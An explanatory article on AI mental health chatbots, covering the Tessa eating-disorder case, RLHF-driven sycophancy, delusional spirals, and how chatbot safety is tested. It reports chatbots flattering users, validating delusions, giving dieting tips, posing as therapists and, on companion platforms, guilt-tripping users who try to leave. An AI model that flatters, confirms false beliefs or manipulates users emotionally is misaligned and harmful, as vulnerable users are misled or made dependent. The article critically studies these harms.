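# AI mental health tools: harmful responses, emotional dependence and the blurred line between artificial and human relationships

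## Kinds of AI mental health tool and the harms at issue

AI mental health tools are computer programs that converse, usually by text, with people seeking help for anxiety, low mood, loneliness or other psychological difficulties. Some are apps offered as treatment or self-help. Others are artificial friends, or general AI assistants that people also use for emotional support. Many users describe comfort and relief, and some trials have found that symptoms improve. Clinicians, researchers and bereaved families have also reported dangerous advice, missed signs of suicide risk, delusions that grew over weeks of conversation, and attachments that displaced relationships with other people.

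### Three kinds of product

A therapy chatbot is designed and offered for mental health support. Woebot and Wysa are the best-known early examples. Ash, from Slingshot AI, and Therabot, a research system from Dartmouth College, are newer. Many of these programs draw on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a treatment in which people learn to notice and revise unhelpful thought patterns. A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, as Replika and the characters on Character.AI do. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, handles a wide range of tasks, from recipes to programming.

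These labels describe the maker's intent, and users often ignore them. Someone who cannot sleep after a breakup can type the same message into any of the three and get a sympathetic answer immediately, at any hour, without the embarrassment of telling a person. Haque and Rubya (2023), in *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps*, analyzed 6,245 app-store reviews of ten mental health chatbots and found that users valued the constant availability and nonjudgmental setting. Their survey of earlier research lists Replika, a companion, alongside Woebot and Wysa.

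Companies and hobbyists blur the categories further. A Character.AI character called "Licensed CBT Therapist" has reportedly hosted nearly 20 million chats (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026, *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*). A conversation with a general-purpose assistant can also change purpose halfway through, such as when a student who wanted help with an essay starts to describe the personal problems that made it late. Laura Erickson-Schroth of The Jed Foundation, a panelist in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* (2026), pointed out that many young people bring emotional problems to chatbots without labeling them as mental health questions. This is one reason survey estimates of such use vary widely.

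### Written replies and generated replies

The software behind a product often matters more than its category. In a scripted, or rule-based, system, people write every reply in advance and the program chooses among them. Woebot Health, the company behind Woebot, said in an article on its website that staff writers composed every line, clinicians reviewed the lines, and the conversation followed something like a very large decision tree. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, determined which branch came next.

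Suppose a user types "I froze in the meeting and everyone saw" to a chatbot that selects from replies people wrote in advance. A classifier might label the message as work stress, and the program then sends the reply for that topic. If the classifier mislabels the message, the user gets a reply meant for a different problem, but still one that a person wrote. The drawback is stiffness. A writer for Scientific American who tried Woebot and Wysa found the chats "prescriptive and flat."

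A large language model (LLM) generates replies rather than choosing them from a prewritten set. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in the text, the model uses all the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

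A model trained only to continue text plausibly may follow a question with five more questions. Developers therefore tune it on examples of good dialogue and then on human ratings. People compare replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Developers then adjust the model to produce more replies of the preferred kind, often using a second model that predicts the ratings. People tend to like replies that agree with them, so this step can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its replies less accurate or works against the user's interests.

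When someone sends a message, the software combines it into a single input with instructions from the company that runs the product, the conversation so far and sometimes notes from earlier conversations. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and they repeat this until the reply is complete. The choice of token usually involves some chance, so the same message can get different replies. The earlier conversation also affects the reply. After two hours of messages about a conspiracy, much of the input is about the conspiracy, and the model has to continue from that input.

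This design is also why the three kinds of product have become more alike. A company can turn the same model into a counselor, a girlfriend or a homework helper largely by changing its instructions. The basic procedure doesn't check whether a reply is true or clinically sound, so a product has such checks only if its maker has trained them into the model or built them around it.

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) reports a trial in which 160 adults were randomly assigned to use either a scripted or a partly generative version of Woebot for two weeks. Users confirmed that the generative version had correctly described 286 of 292 problems (98%), compared with 178 of 258 (69%) for the scripted version. Satisfaction and users' sense of a bond with the program were almost the same in both groups.

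The researchers also read all 2,207 generated replies and found no diagnoses, medical advice or offensive language. One reply was inappropriate, though. When a user mentioned being hungover, the program responded with a remark about having a good time and creating memories. The system was also tightly restricted. Messages that a classifier flagged for possible intent to harm never reached the LLM, and the software checked every generated reply before the user saw it. Because the trial also excluded people who had a suicide plan or had made a recent attempt, it provides little evidence about how an open-ended assistant would respond to someone in crisis.

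### From ELIZA to generative chatbots

People confided in chatbots long before LLMs existed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on how people and machines converse, and did not plan to invent the chatbot, let alone an automated therapist. The therapist was one of the scripts ELIZA could run.

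In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program's simple method with worked examples. The program scanned a sentence for keywords and matched it against a template. Given "It seems that you hate me," it found "you" and "me," kept the word between them and added a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you." If it found no keyword, it printed a generic remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

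Weizenbaum had his program ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist is "free to assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world." A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum wrote that the patient supplies this assumption, and that it maintains the patient's sense of being heard whether or not anyone has understood.

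Weizenbaum had not expected people to respond so strongly to ELIZA. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, collects his accounts of the best-known episode. His secretary had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine. She typed a few sentences to it, then asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" In 1976 he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people." According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, people still felt a sense of intimacy with the program even after he explained how it worked.

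This evidence is anecdotal and comes mostly from Weizenbaum himself. The project has been unable to identify the secretary, and it found archive drafts which suggest that Weizenbaum tidied up his famous sample conversation before publishing it. By "delusional" he meant that users credited a program with understanding, not that they were psychotic. The anecdotes cannot show how common such reactions were, but they do show that anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to a machine, can occur even when the software is not fluent and users know it is a machine.

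Commercial therapy chatbots kept the scripts but got better at interpreting what users typed. Woebot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017. Wysa, also scripted at first, became one of its best-known rivals. In the app-store reviews that Haque and Rubya studied, some users had grown so attached to a chatbot that they preferred it to friends and family, and the chatbots often failed to recognize a crisis. Reviewers are self-selected, so the reviews can't establish how common these problems are.

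The release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020 led to products that compose their own replies. Wysa added generative AI within a rule-based framework, and newer tools such as Ebb (from the meditation company Headspace) and Ash use LLMs. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported that Woebot Health would instead retire its app on June 30, 2025. Golden and Aboujaoude attribute the closure to regulatory uncertainty and a wider preference for generative systems.

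### The Tessa case

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, switched from scripted to generated replies in public, and the switch went badly. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, had funded researchers to build it. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022) describes their approach, which was to write the conversations by hand, including the responses to what users might type, and keep refining them. The resulting program of eight ten-minute conversations reduced concerns about weight and shape among American women at risk, according to a summary of earlier trials in *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health* (2023).

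In spring 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was closing its staffed helpline and promoting a chatbot called Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) recounts that Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The first answer mentioned "healthy eating habits," and further questions brought tips on losing weight. NEDA disabled the chatbot on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the association screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use* (Morris, 2023) noted that this was also less than a week after the news that Tessa would replace the helpline's staff. NEDA later said that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa had been separate decisions and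 that it had never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection.

The year before, Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had added what its founder, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature," which used generative AI. Tessa kept its name but could now compose new answers to users' questions. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the organization about it and that it would not have approved.

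The scripted side of Tessa had problems too, not just the generative feature. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity, had complained about messages that urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with "healthy" ones. Rauws said those lines were scripted, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who had helped lead the design, denied that her team wrote them. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (2023) disputes that Tessa was ever purely rule-based. It cites a user who wrote of hating their appearance and having no friends, and received a reply that began "Keep on recognising your great qualities!"

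Scripts have the advantage that people can inspect their text. After Ostroff's complaint, someone found the lines about snacks and removed them, but nobody could have listed everything the generative feature might produce. Some developers have stayed with scripts partly for that reason. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (2026) reports that JEM, a rule-based chatbot, was still serving people with body image and eating concerns in both countries that year, with high user satisfaction. The screenshots establish what Tessa produced, but no one has measured how many users saw such replies or what happened to those users.

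### The harms at issue

Tessa's dieting tips are one kind of harm among many. The widest map comes from Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, who gathered 119 articles and sorted the harms into five groups:

- direct psychiatric and psychological harms, such as suicidal thoughts or delusions
- relational and behavioral harms, such as dependence and withdrawal from other people
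- cognitive and educational harms, such as weaker performance after handing one's thinking to a chatbot
- safety failures in what chatbots produce
- governance, privacy and structural risks

The first three groups are harms to people. The other two are faults in products and their oversight that might lead to such harm. The difference matters because a fault may not cause harm, as when a user ignores a terrible reply. The research is very uneven across topics.

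| Topic of the articles | Number | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harms in general | 32 | Argument and commentary only |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests of chatbot replies to prepared messages |
| Overreliance for thinking and study | 15 | Correlational studies and interviews, with 3 experiments |
| Dependence on chatbots as social partners | 36 | 19 correlational studies at a single point in time |
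| "AI psychosis" | 7 | 6 conceptual articles, 1 test of chatbot replies |

Diel and colleagues left out research on benefits, included preprints and did not grade the quality of the studies. They warn readers not to conclude that chatbots do more harm than good.

Five problems recur in tests, clinical reports and lawsuits. Harmful advice is a reply that would make the user worse or put them in danger if they followed it. It includes hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Whether advice is harmful can depend on who receives it. Maxwell remarked that Tessa's tips might sound benign to most people, but a focus on weight loss worsens an eating disorder. A vulnerable user is someone whose age, illness, isolation or current crisis makes harm from a bad reply or a strong attachment more likely.

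A crisis response is what a chatbot does, such as asking about safety or referring the user to a helpline, when a user shows signs of suicide risk or other immediate danger. A chatbot can fail by not recognizing the danger or by handling it badly afterward. Experts in the National Academy of Medicine discussion judged that ChatGPT and Gemini respond quickly to disclosures of distress and point to reliable resources, but concluded that chatbots in general do not consistently identify a crisis while it is happening.

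A chatbot confirms a false belief when it treats an unfounded idea as true, whether that idea is a wrong guess about a friend's motives or a psychotic delusion. In a delusional spiral, the user and chatbot build up such a belief together over a long exchange. "AI psychosis" is a press term, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use.

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that the user finds hard to reduce and that harms other relationships or daily life. Daily use or fondness alone does not qualify. Diel and colleagues note that bonds with chatbots can be good for people. They also found that many questionnaires on dependence take their items from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, which nobody has properly validated for chatbots.

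Users can also mistake the program for a clinician or a person. Some chatbots have presented themselves as licensed nurses or therapists. Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, warn of an illusion of human help and add that people with mental illness may not realize that a chatbot cannot care for them in a crisis. Other users know they are typing to software but still feel that it understands them, as Weizenbaum's secretary apparently did, so a notice that the chatbot is a machine gives them no new information.

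## How a conversation can reinforce harmful beliefs or create dependence

Harm that builds over weeks of conversation is harder to explain than a single bad reply, such as Tessa's dieting tips, because each message may look reasonable on its own. Researchers have proposed mechanisms by which conversations could strengthen a false belief or create an attachment that the user struggles to give up. Experiments support parts of these explanations, but other parts rest on simulations or on analogies with infant attachment and drug addiction.

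### Training on short-term approval

Sycophancy stems partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a model on human ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes earlier work which found that raters are more likely to prefer a reply that matches the user's views. Raters can't check whether a user's sister meant to insult her the way they can check a sum, so they can easily mistake agreement for quality.

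*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when tuning turns this preference into a stronger tendency. In an idealized version of the process, tuning multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward), where the reward is the reply's predicted rating, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. β represents how hard the developers push for high ratings.

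Suppose an untuned model endorses a user's false claim in 30% of its replies, and endorsing replies score one point higher than correcting ones. Tuning raises the share of endorsing replies to about 54% at β = 1 and about 76% at β = 2. If the untuned model almost never endorses the claim, tuning has almost nothing to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted behavior in every configuration they tried.

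An OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

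Users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no prelaunch test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." The episode fits the theory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal because OpenAI released several changes together.

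### The feedback loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining the harm requires considering both the chatbot's tendencies and the user's. In psychiatry, a *folie à deux* is a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The paper proposes that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot, without assuming that the chatbot believes anything.

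Their example starts with an employee who tells a chatbot that the team did not invite them to lunch and that it felt intentional. A sycophantic chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable. Like most people, the employee gives extra weight to information that fits an existing belief, and reads the reply as an outside opinion from a knowledgeable, sympathetic source. The employee may then express less doubt and bring up an older slight, so the chatbot's reply starts from a stronger version of the claim.

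As the suspicion grows, the employee may also come to believe that the chatbot understands them better than the team does. If the employee then sees less of other people, fewer of them can suggest that somebody simply forgot.

A social media feed can also reinforce what people already think, but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) argues that the feed's influence is largely one-way. In a chatbot conversation, the user shapes each reply, and the reply then shapes the user's next message.

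Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop in 300 simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with varying levels of paranoia and the other playing the chatbot. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Higher paranoia in a message from either side predicted higher paranoia in the other's next message. However, the simulated users had instructions to act paranoid, and some of the chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia. The simulation shows that a model's text adapts to a paranoid partner, but it can't show that a person's beliefs would change in the same way. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

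*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) hypothesizes a very similar "delusional feedback loop" with four components: an existing vulnerability, exposure to a chatbot, validation of a distorted belief, and repetition. The paper's 35 sources are a mix of case reports, surveys and opinion articles, so they illustrate the loop but don't test it.

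### When agreement carries no evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how someone can become too confident by counting agreement as confirmation. Suppose a man thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that his colleagues are plotting to get him fired. He tells a chatbot, it agrees, and he treats the reply as doubling the odds. After six such replies, the odds are 64 to 19, or a probability of about 77%.

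Each time the chatbot agrees, the odds that the plot is real should be multiplied by how likely the chatbot is to agree if the plot is real, divided by how likely it is to agree if there is no plot. Doubling the odds is correct only if the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when the plot is real. If it is equally likely to agree either way, the ratio is one, so its replies are not evidence and the belief should stay at 5% however many times it agrees.

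If a chatbot agreed with every true suspicion and 90% of false ones, six agreeing replies would justify raising a user's confidence in a suspicion to only about 9%. Even that figure assumes the replies are independent, which is unlikely when each one builds on the same conversation.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, found that even a simulated user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly is vulnerable to delusional spiraling. She considers one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out giving each answer a 50% chance. In each round she states an opinion, picking "safe" or "dangerous" with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial reply reports one of them at random. A sycophantic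 reply reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if that means inventing a result.

Because the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, each reply multiplies or divides the odds she assigns to the false answer by 1.5, the ratio of 60% to 40%. She becomes 99% sure of the false answer after twelve more replies for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. The program is not designed to favor the false answer, but a few misleading replies early on make her more likely to say she believes it, and sycophantic replies then support it. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds.

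Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled these trusting users less often, so the harm did not come from inaccuracy alone. As remedies, they tried restricting the chatbot to true evidence, making the user aware that it might be sycophantic, and doing both. The table compares the rate of catastrophic spirals in each case with the rate for a chatbot that is always impartial.

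| Evidence the chatbot can report | User | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| True or invented | Unaware of sycophancy | Above the impartial rate even when 10% of replies are sycophantic, rising to half of conversations at 100% |
| True only | Unaware of sycophancy | Less common, but still above the impartial rate from 10% |
| True or invented | Aware of possible sycophancy | Much less common; above the impartial rate from 10% to 50%, declining from about 60% |
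| True only | Aware of possible sycophancy | Less common than for unaware users, but above the impartial rate from 20% |

The aware user can handle constant agreement fairly easily. She notices the pattern, concludes that the replies tell her little and keeps her belief near 50%, just as the man with the 5% suspicion should have kept his at 5%. Occasional flattery is harder to detect, especially when every reported fact is true. A chatbot can mislead just by choosing which true facts to report, for instance by mentioning one severe allergic reaction and leaving out a large study that found no danger.

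The simulations show that a spiral doesn't require a foolish or ill user, but they can't establish how often spirals happen in practice. The simulated user consults nobody else, and the rates fall if she starts out leaning toward the truth. The realistic level of sycophancy is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate it at 50% to 70%, based on SycEval, a benchmark of mathematics and medical questions. *An Echo Chamber of One* cites a stricter measure from the same benchmark, by which models abandoned a correct answer to match a user's mistaken belief in 14.66% of cases.

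Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way and then tested it on people. In their account, a sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from the user's hypothesis instead of from the world, so each user grows more certain of whatever they guessed, even though the average belief across many users doesn't change.

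In one experiment, 557 adults saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule behind it over three rounds with a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but it is easy to guess a narrower one, such as "goes up by two." A helpful chatbot would offer sequences that show the narrower guess is wrong.

| Chatbot's behavior | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
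|---|---|---|
| Random even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradicted the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that confirmed the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behavior | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot was not instructed to flatter users, but its effects were statistically equivalent to those of the version that deliberately confirmed guesses. A fifth version, instructed to praise users but not told which sequences to show, had a discovery rate of 11.8%, which hints that the choice of examples may matter more than praise. The experiment supports the mechanism, but final ratings were missing most often in the random-sequence group, and the typical participant spent about five minutes on a number puzzle with little at stake. Beliefs about one's family or one's own importance may behave differently.

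### Role-play and human-like language

Agreement can be more persuasive when it seems to come from somebody. Dohnány and colleagues use "role-play" to mean a model's ability to adopt whatever character the conversation suggests. A user can set that character by accident. After a hundred messages that address the chatbot as a newly awakened mind, a plausible next reply is one that such a mind might write. The user may then take the reply as confirmation of an idea that came from their own messages.

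*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied chat logs in which some conversations appeared to begin as role-play or fiction and slowly turned into genuine delusional belief.

Even without an assigned character, chatbots write in the first person, make jokes and sometimes claim to have feelings, which encourages users to attribute human qualities to them. Their tone can also mislead users. A friend's certainty is usually some evidence that the friend is right, but a chatbot can sound just as confident when it is wrong.

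Dohnány and colleagues found little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people easier to mislead. They cite a study using general knowledge questions in which seeing the chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in belief better than seeing it as conscious did. Someone who sees the chatbot purely as an expert tool may therefore be just as easy to mislead as someone who sees it as a friend.

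### Attachment to a companion

Dependence needs a separate explanation, since people can trust a chatbot's answers without missing it when it is gone. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, draws on attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. The theory holds that distress triggers an innate drive to seek out someone who seems reliable and protective. De Freitas looks for the four standard markers of attachment in users of companion chatbots:

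- **Staying close.** Some Replika users keep the app open while they work, and in one study users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.
- **Distress at separation.** Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology, though less than the loss of a pet.
- **A safe haven.** Experiments have found temporary relief from loneliness, mainly because users felt heard.
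- **A secure base.** A good attachment gives people the confidence to explore the world without the attachment figure. Some users practice social skills with companions, but De Freitas considers the evidence for this marker the most tentative.

Much of this evidence comes from active Replika users, who presumably keep using the app because it suits them. De Freitas also argues that attachment can be beneficial. A companion that gave someone the confidence to call a friend would be acting as a good attachment figure does.

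De Freitas is more concerned about features that exploit the urge to care for someone who seems to be in distress. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" Logging off then means giving up a source of comfort and seeming to abandon someone in need. De Freitas predicts that these appeals will work better on users who are more attached, and that feeling responsible for the chatbot will help explain why some users withdraw from people. Both predictions still need testing.

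The chatbot only simulates the need it expresses in such messages. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, point out that people benefit from negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for them, and that a chatbot has no tangible needs to meet. A user can therefore feel guilty about neglecting a chatbot without getting the benefits that come from helping a partner.

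### Liking, wanting and mistaking comfort for treatment

People sometimes keep returning to an experience that no longer gives them much pleasure. Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure itself, from wanting, the urge to seek the experience again. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, trace this distinction to experiments on rats. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in key brain regions never ate voluntarily, but their faces showed normal signs of pleasure when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more, but they didn't appear to enjoy it more.

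Robinson and Berridge theorize that repeated drug use makes this system more reactive in vulnerable people. Reminders of the drug trigger stronger wanting, while liking stays the same or declines. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of a similar split between wanting and liking. In its four-week trial, users found chatbots tuned to seek a relationship less engaging over time, but grew sadder about ending conversations.

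The parallel is limited because sadness reported on a questionnaire is not the same as a craving set off by a reminder, and a similar pattern of ratings doesn't establish a similar process in the brain. But if liking and wanting do diverge, training on short-term approval has a weakness, because ratings of single conversations measure how much people like a chatbot at first and don't capture the later decline in liking or the growth in wanting.

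Some users may also mistake the comfort of a chatbot's simulated empathy for therapy. This resembles what research ethics calls a "therapeutic misconception", in which a trial participant believes that procedures designed to collect data are there to treat them. Smith and colleagues report that critics of companion chatbots have a related worry about people relying on something incapable of genuine empathy.

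The error matters because treatment is sometimes uncomfortable. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask again and again whether they turned off the stove, and therapy commonly involves learning to do without the reassurance. A chatbot that kindly reassures them every time relieves the anxiety but strengthens the habit of asking. The user may feel better after each exchange, conclude that the treatment is working and put off seeing a clinician. For chatbots, this is still an argument by analogy. To test it, researchers would need to ask users what they think the program is doing for them, then check whether those who call it treatment are slower to seek care.

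### Whether illness or loneliness comes first

An objection to all these accounts is that cause and effect may be reversed. Someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness, and lonely people may seek out AI companions because they are lonely. Delusions have long featured the technology of the day, including radio and television, but the technology did not necessarily cause them. On this view, the person would have deteriorated in much the same way whatever the chatbot replied.

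Mehta and colleagues compared the two explanations using 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. An LLM judge marked each message that endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which earlier messages from both sides could influence later ones, and compared it with a version in which the chatbot had no influence on the person. The two-way model fitted the data much better.

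The person's delusional messages had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies. The chatbot's effect on the person was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest cumulative effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This suggests that sycophancy is only part of the problem, because a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to stay consistent with what it has written.

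This is better evidence than a simulation, but it depends on timing. One message may help predict another because it caused it, or because something outside the log influenced both. For example, sleeping less each night might make a person's messages increasingly delusional, while the chatbot's replies follow along. The 19 people had also donated their logs to a study of chatbot harms, so the logs provide little evidence about typical users. Finally, about a third of the user messages that the judge marked as delusional were not delusional according to a majority of three human raters.

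Randomly assigning people to different chatbots could help show whether illness alone strengthens a belief or the chatbot's replies also contribute. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose supervised, low-risk experiments that compare chatbots with different levels of sycophancy. Before and after a conversation, researchers could measure how certain participants are of a belief, whether they would still consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to continue. If illness alone drives the change, both groups should end up equally certain, so a difference between them would suggest that the replies matter. Inducing a long delusional episode would be unethical, so such trials would have to use milder beliefs and shorter conversations.

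Similarly, if loneliness leads people to use chatbots but chatbots don't affect loneliness, lonely participants should choose to use them more, but the style of chatbot they are assigned should make no difference to how lonely they are a month later. Outside the laboratory, a sudden product change could serve as a rough substitute for random assignment. OpenAI released its sycophantic update and withdrew it within days for reasons unrelated to any user's health, so a rise and fall in delusional messages over those dates would be hard to attribute to illness.

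Both explanations can be true of the same person. A delusion that a doctor recorded before the first conversation cannot have started with the chatbot, but its replies may still have made the delusion worse.

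## Tests with scripted, simulated and replayed conversations

Researchers can test a chatbot by sending it messages that a distressed user might write, or once did write, and scoring the replies. They can't ethically make someone suicidal or delusional to see how it responds. Nobody seeking help takes part, so these tests measure what a chatbot writes, not whether it harms anyone. Their main advantage is that researchers can test dozens of models on identical cases.

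Two large benchmarks (standard sets of test cases with fixed scoring rules) from 2026 give very different impressions. The leading models handle high-risk conversations almost perfectly on K-Bench, but on DelusionEval a substantial share of replies from every family of models are still of the kinds that appear in delusional spirals.

### Three ways to stage a conversation

The simplest method is to write the user's messages in advance and send the same ones to every chatbot. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, did this with two short scripts, one about a relationship problem and one that moved from depression and social anxiety to suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists and a set of chatbots from May 2024, including GPT-4 and Replika, answered the same messages. On average, the chatbots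 made 7.4 suggestions, compared with 3.0 for the therapists, and asked for more detail 3.4 times, compared with 6.6.

The scripted messages were fixed in advance, so a therapist who asked a good question never got an answer. This kind of test can show that a chatbot asks too few questions, but not how it would use the answers.

Researchers can let the conversation develop by having a second LLM play the patient. They give it a history, symptoms, a manner of speaking and often a schedule for what to disclose, and it responds to whatever the tested chatbot writes. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually elaborate version for alcohol use disorder. Before each message, the simulated patient interprets the chatbot's last reply in light of its assigned beliefs, updates ten ratings such as hopelessness,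 briefly explains any change, chooses a way of coping and then writes its answer. For example, a patient who believes he is beyond help might take advice to stop drinking completely as a demand he is bound to fail, and his hopelessness might rise from 4 to 5 out of 5.

The program also simulates what happens to the patient in the week between sessions, including whether they relapse, drop out or attempt suicide. In 369 sessions with 15 simulated patients, Steenstra and colleagues found that AI therapists sometimes validated delusions and failed to de-escalate suicide risk. The six systems tested included ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. The transcripts show these failures directly. The simulated relapses are weaker evidence because each is one model's prediction of how another model's words would affect a person.

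A third method replays real conversations. Researchers take a conversation that someone had with an older chatbot, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. They score that reply, replace it with the original and move on to the user's next message.

Replaying logged conversations preserves the strangeness and personal detail of real messages, which are hard to invent. But the user was replying to a different chatbot. For example, the new model might tell a user that it has no feelings, when her next message in the log was a reply to a chatbot that had just said it loved her.

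### How people and LLM judges score replies

Clinicians usually help write the scoring criteria and may rate a sample of conversations themselves. They might answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply suggests professional help, or rate how worrying a reply is from 1 to 10. Rating thousands of conversations by hand takes too long, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria. They then compare its scores with people's scores for the same replies.

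Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested language models as judges on 64 replies to messages adapted from published descriptions of patients with psychosis. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Agreement between two human raters was .80. Against the human consensus, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored .75, Qwen .68 and Kimi .56. A majority vote of the three models scored .74, no better than Gemini alone.

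Agreement varied widely between questions. Gemini matched the human consensus perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but the majority vote reached only .34 on whether a reply embellished a delusion. LLM judges were least reliable on one of the behaviors that matter most in a delusional spiral. The human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so even their consensus might differ from a psychiatrist's view.

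Clinicians disagree with one another too. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning individual replies were. The correlation between a clinician's ratings and the LLM judge's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. The judge agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but neither correlation is high.

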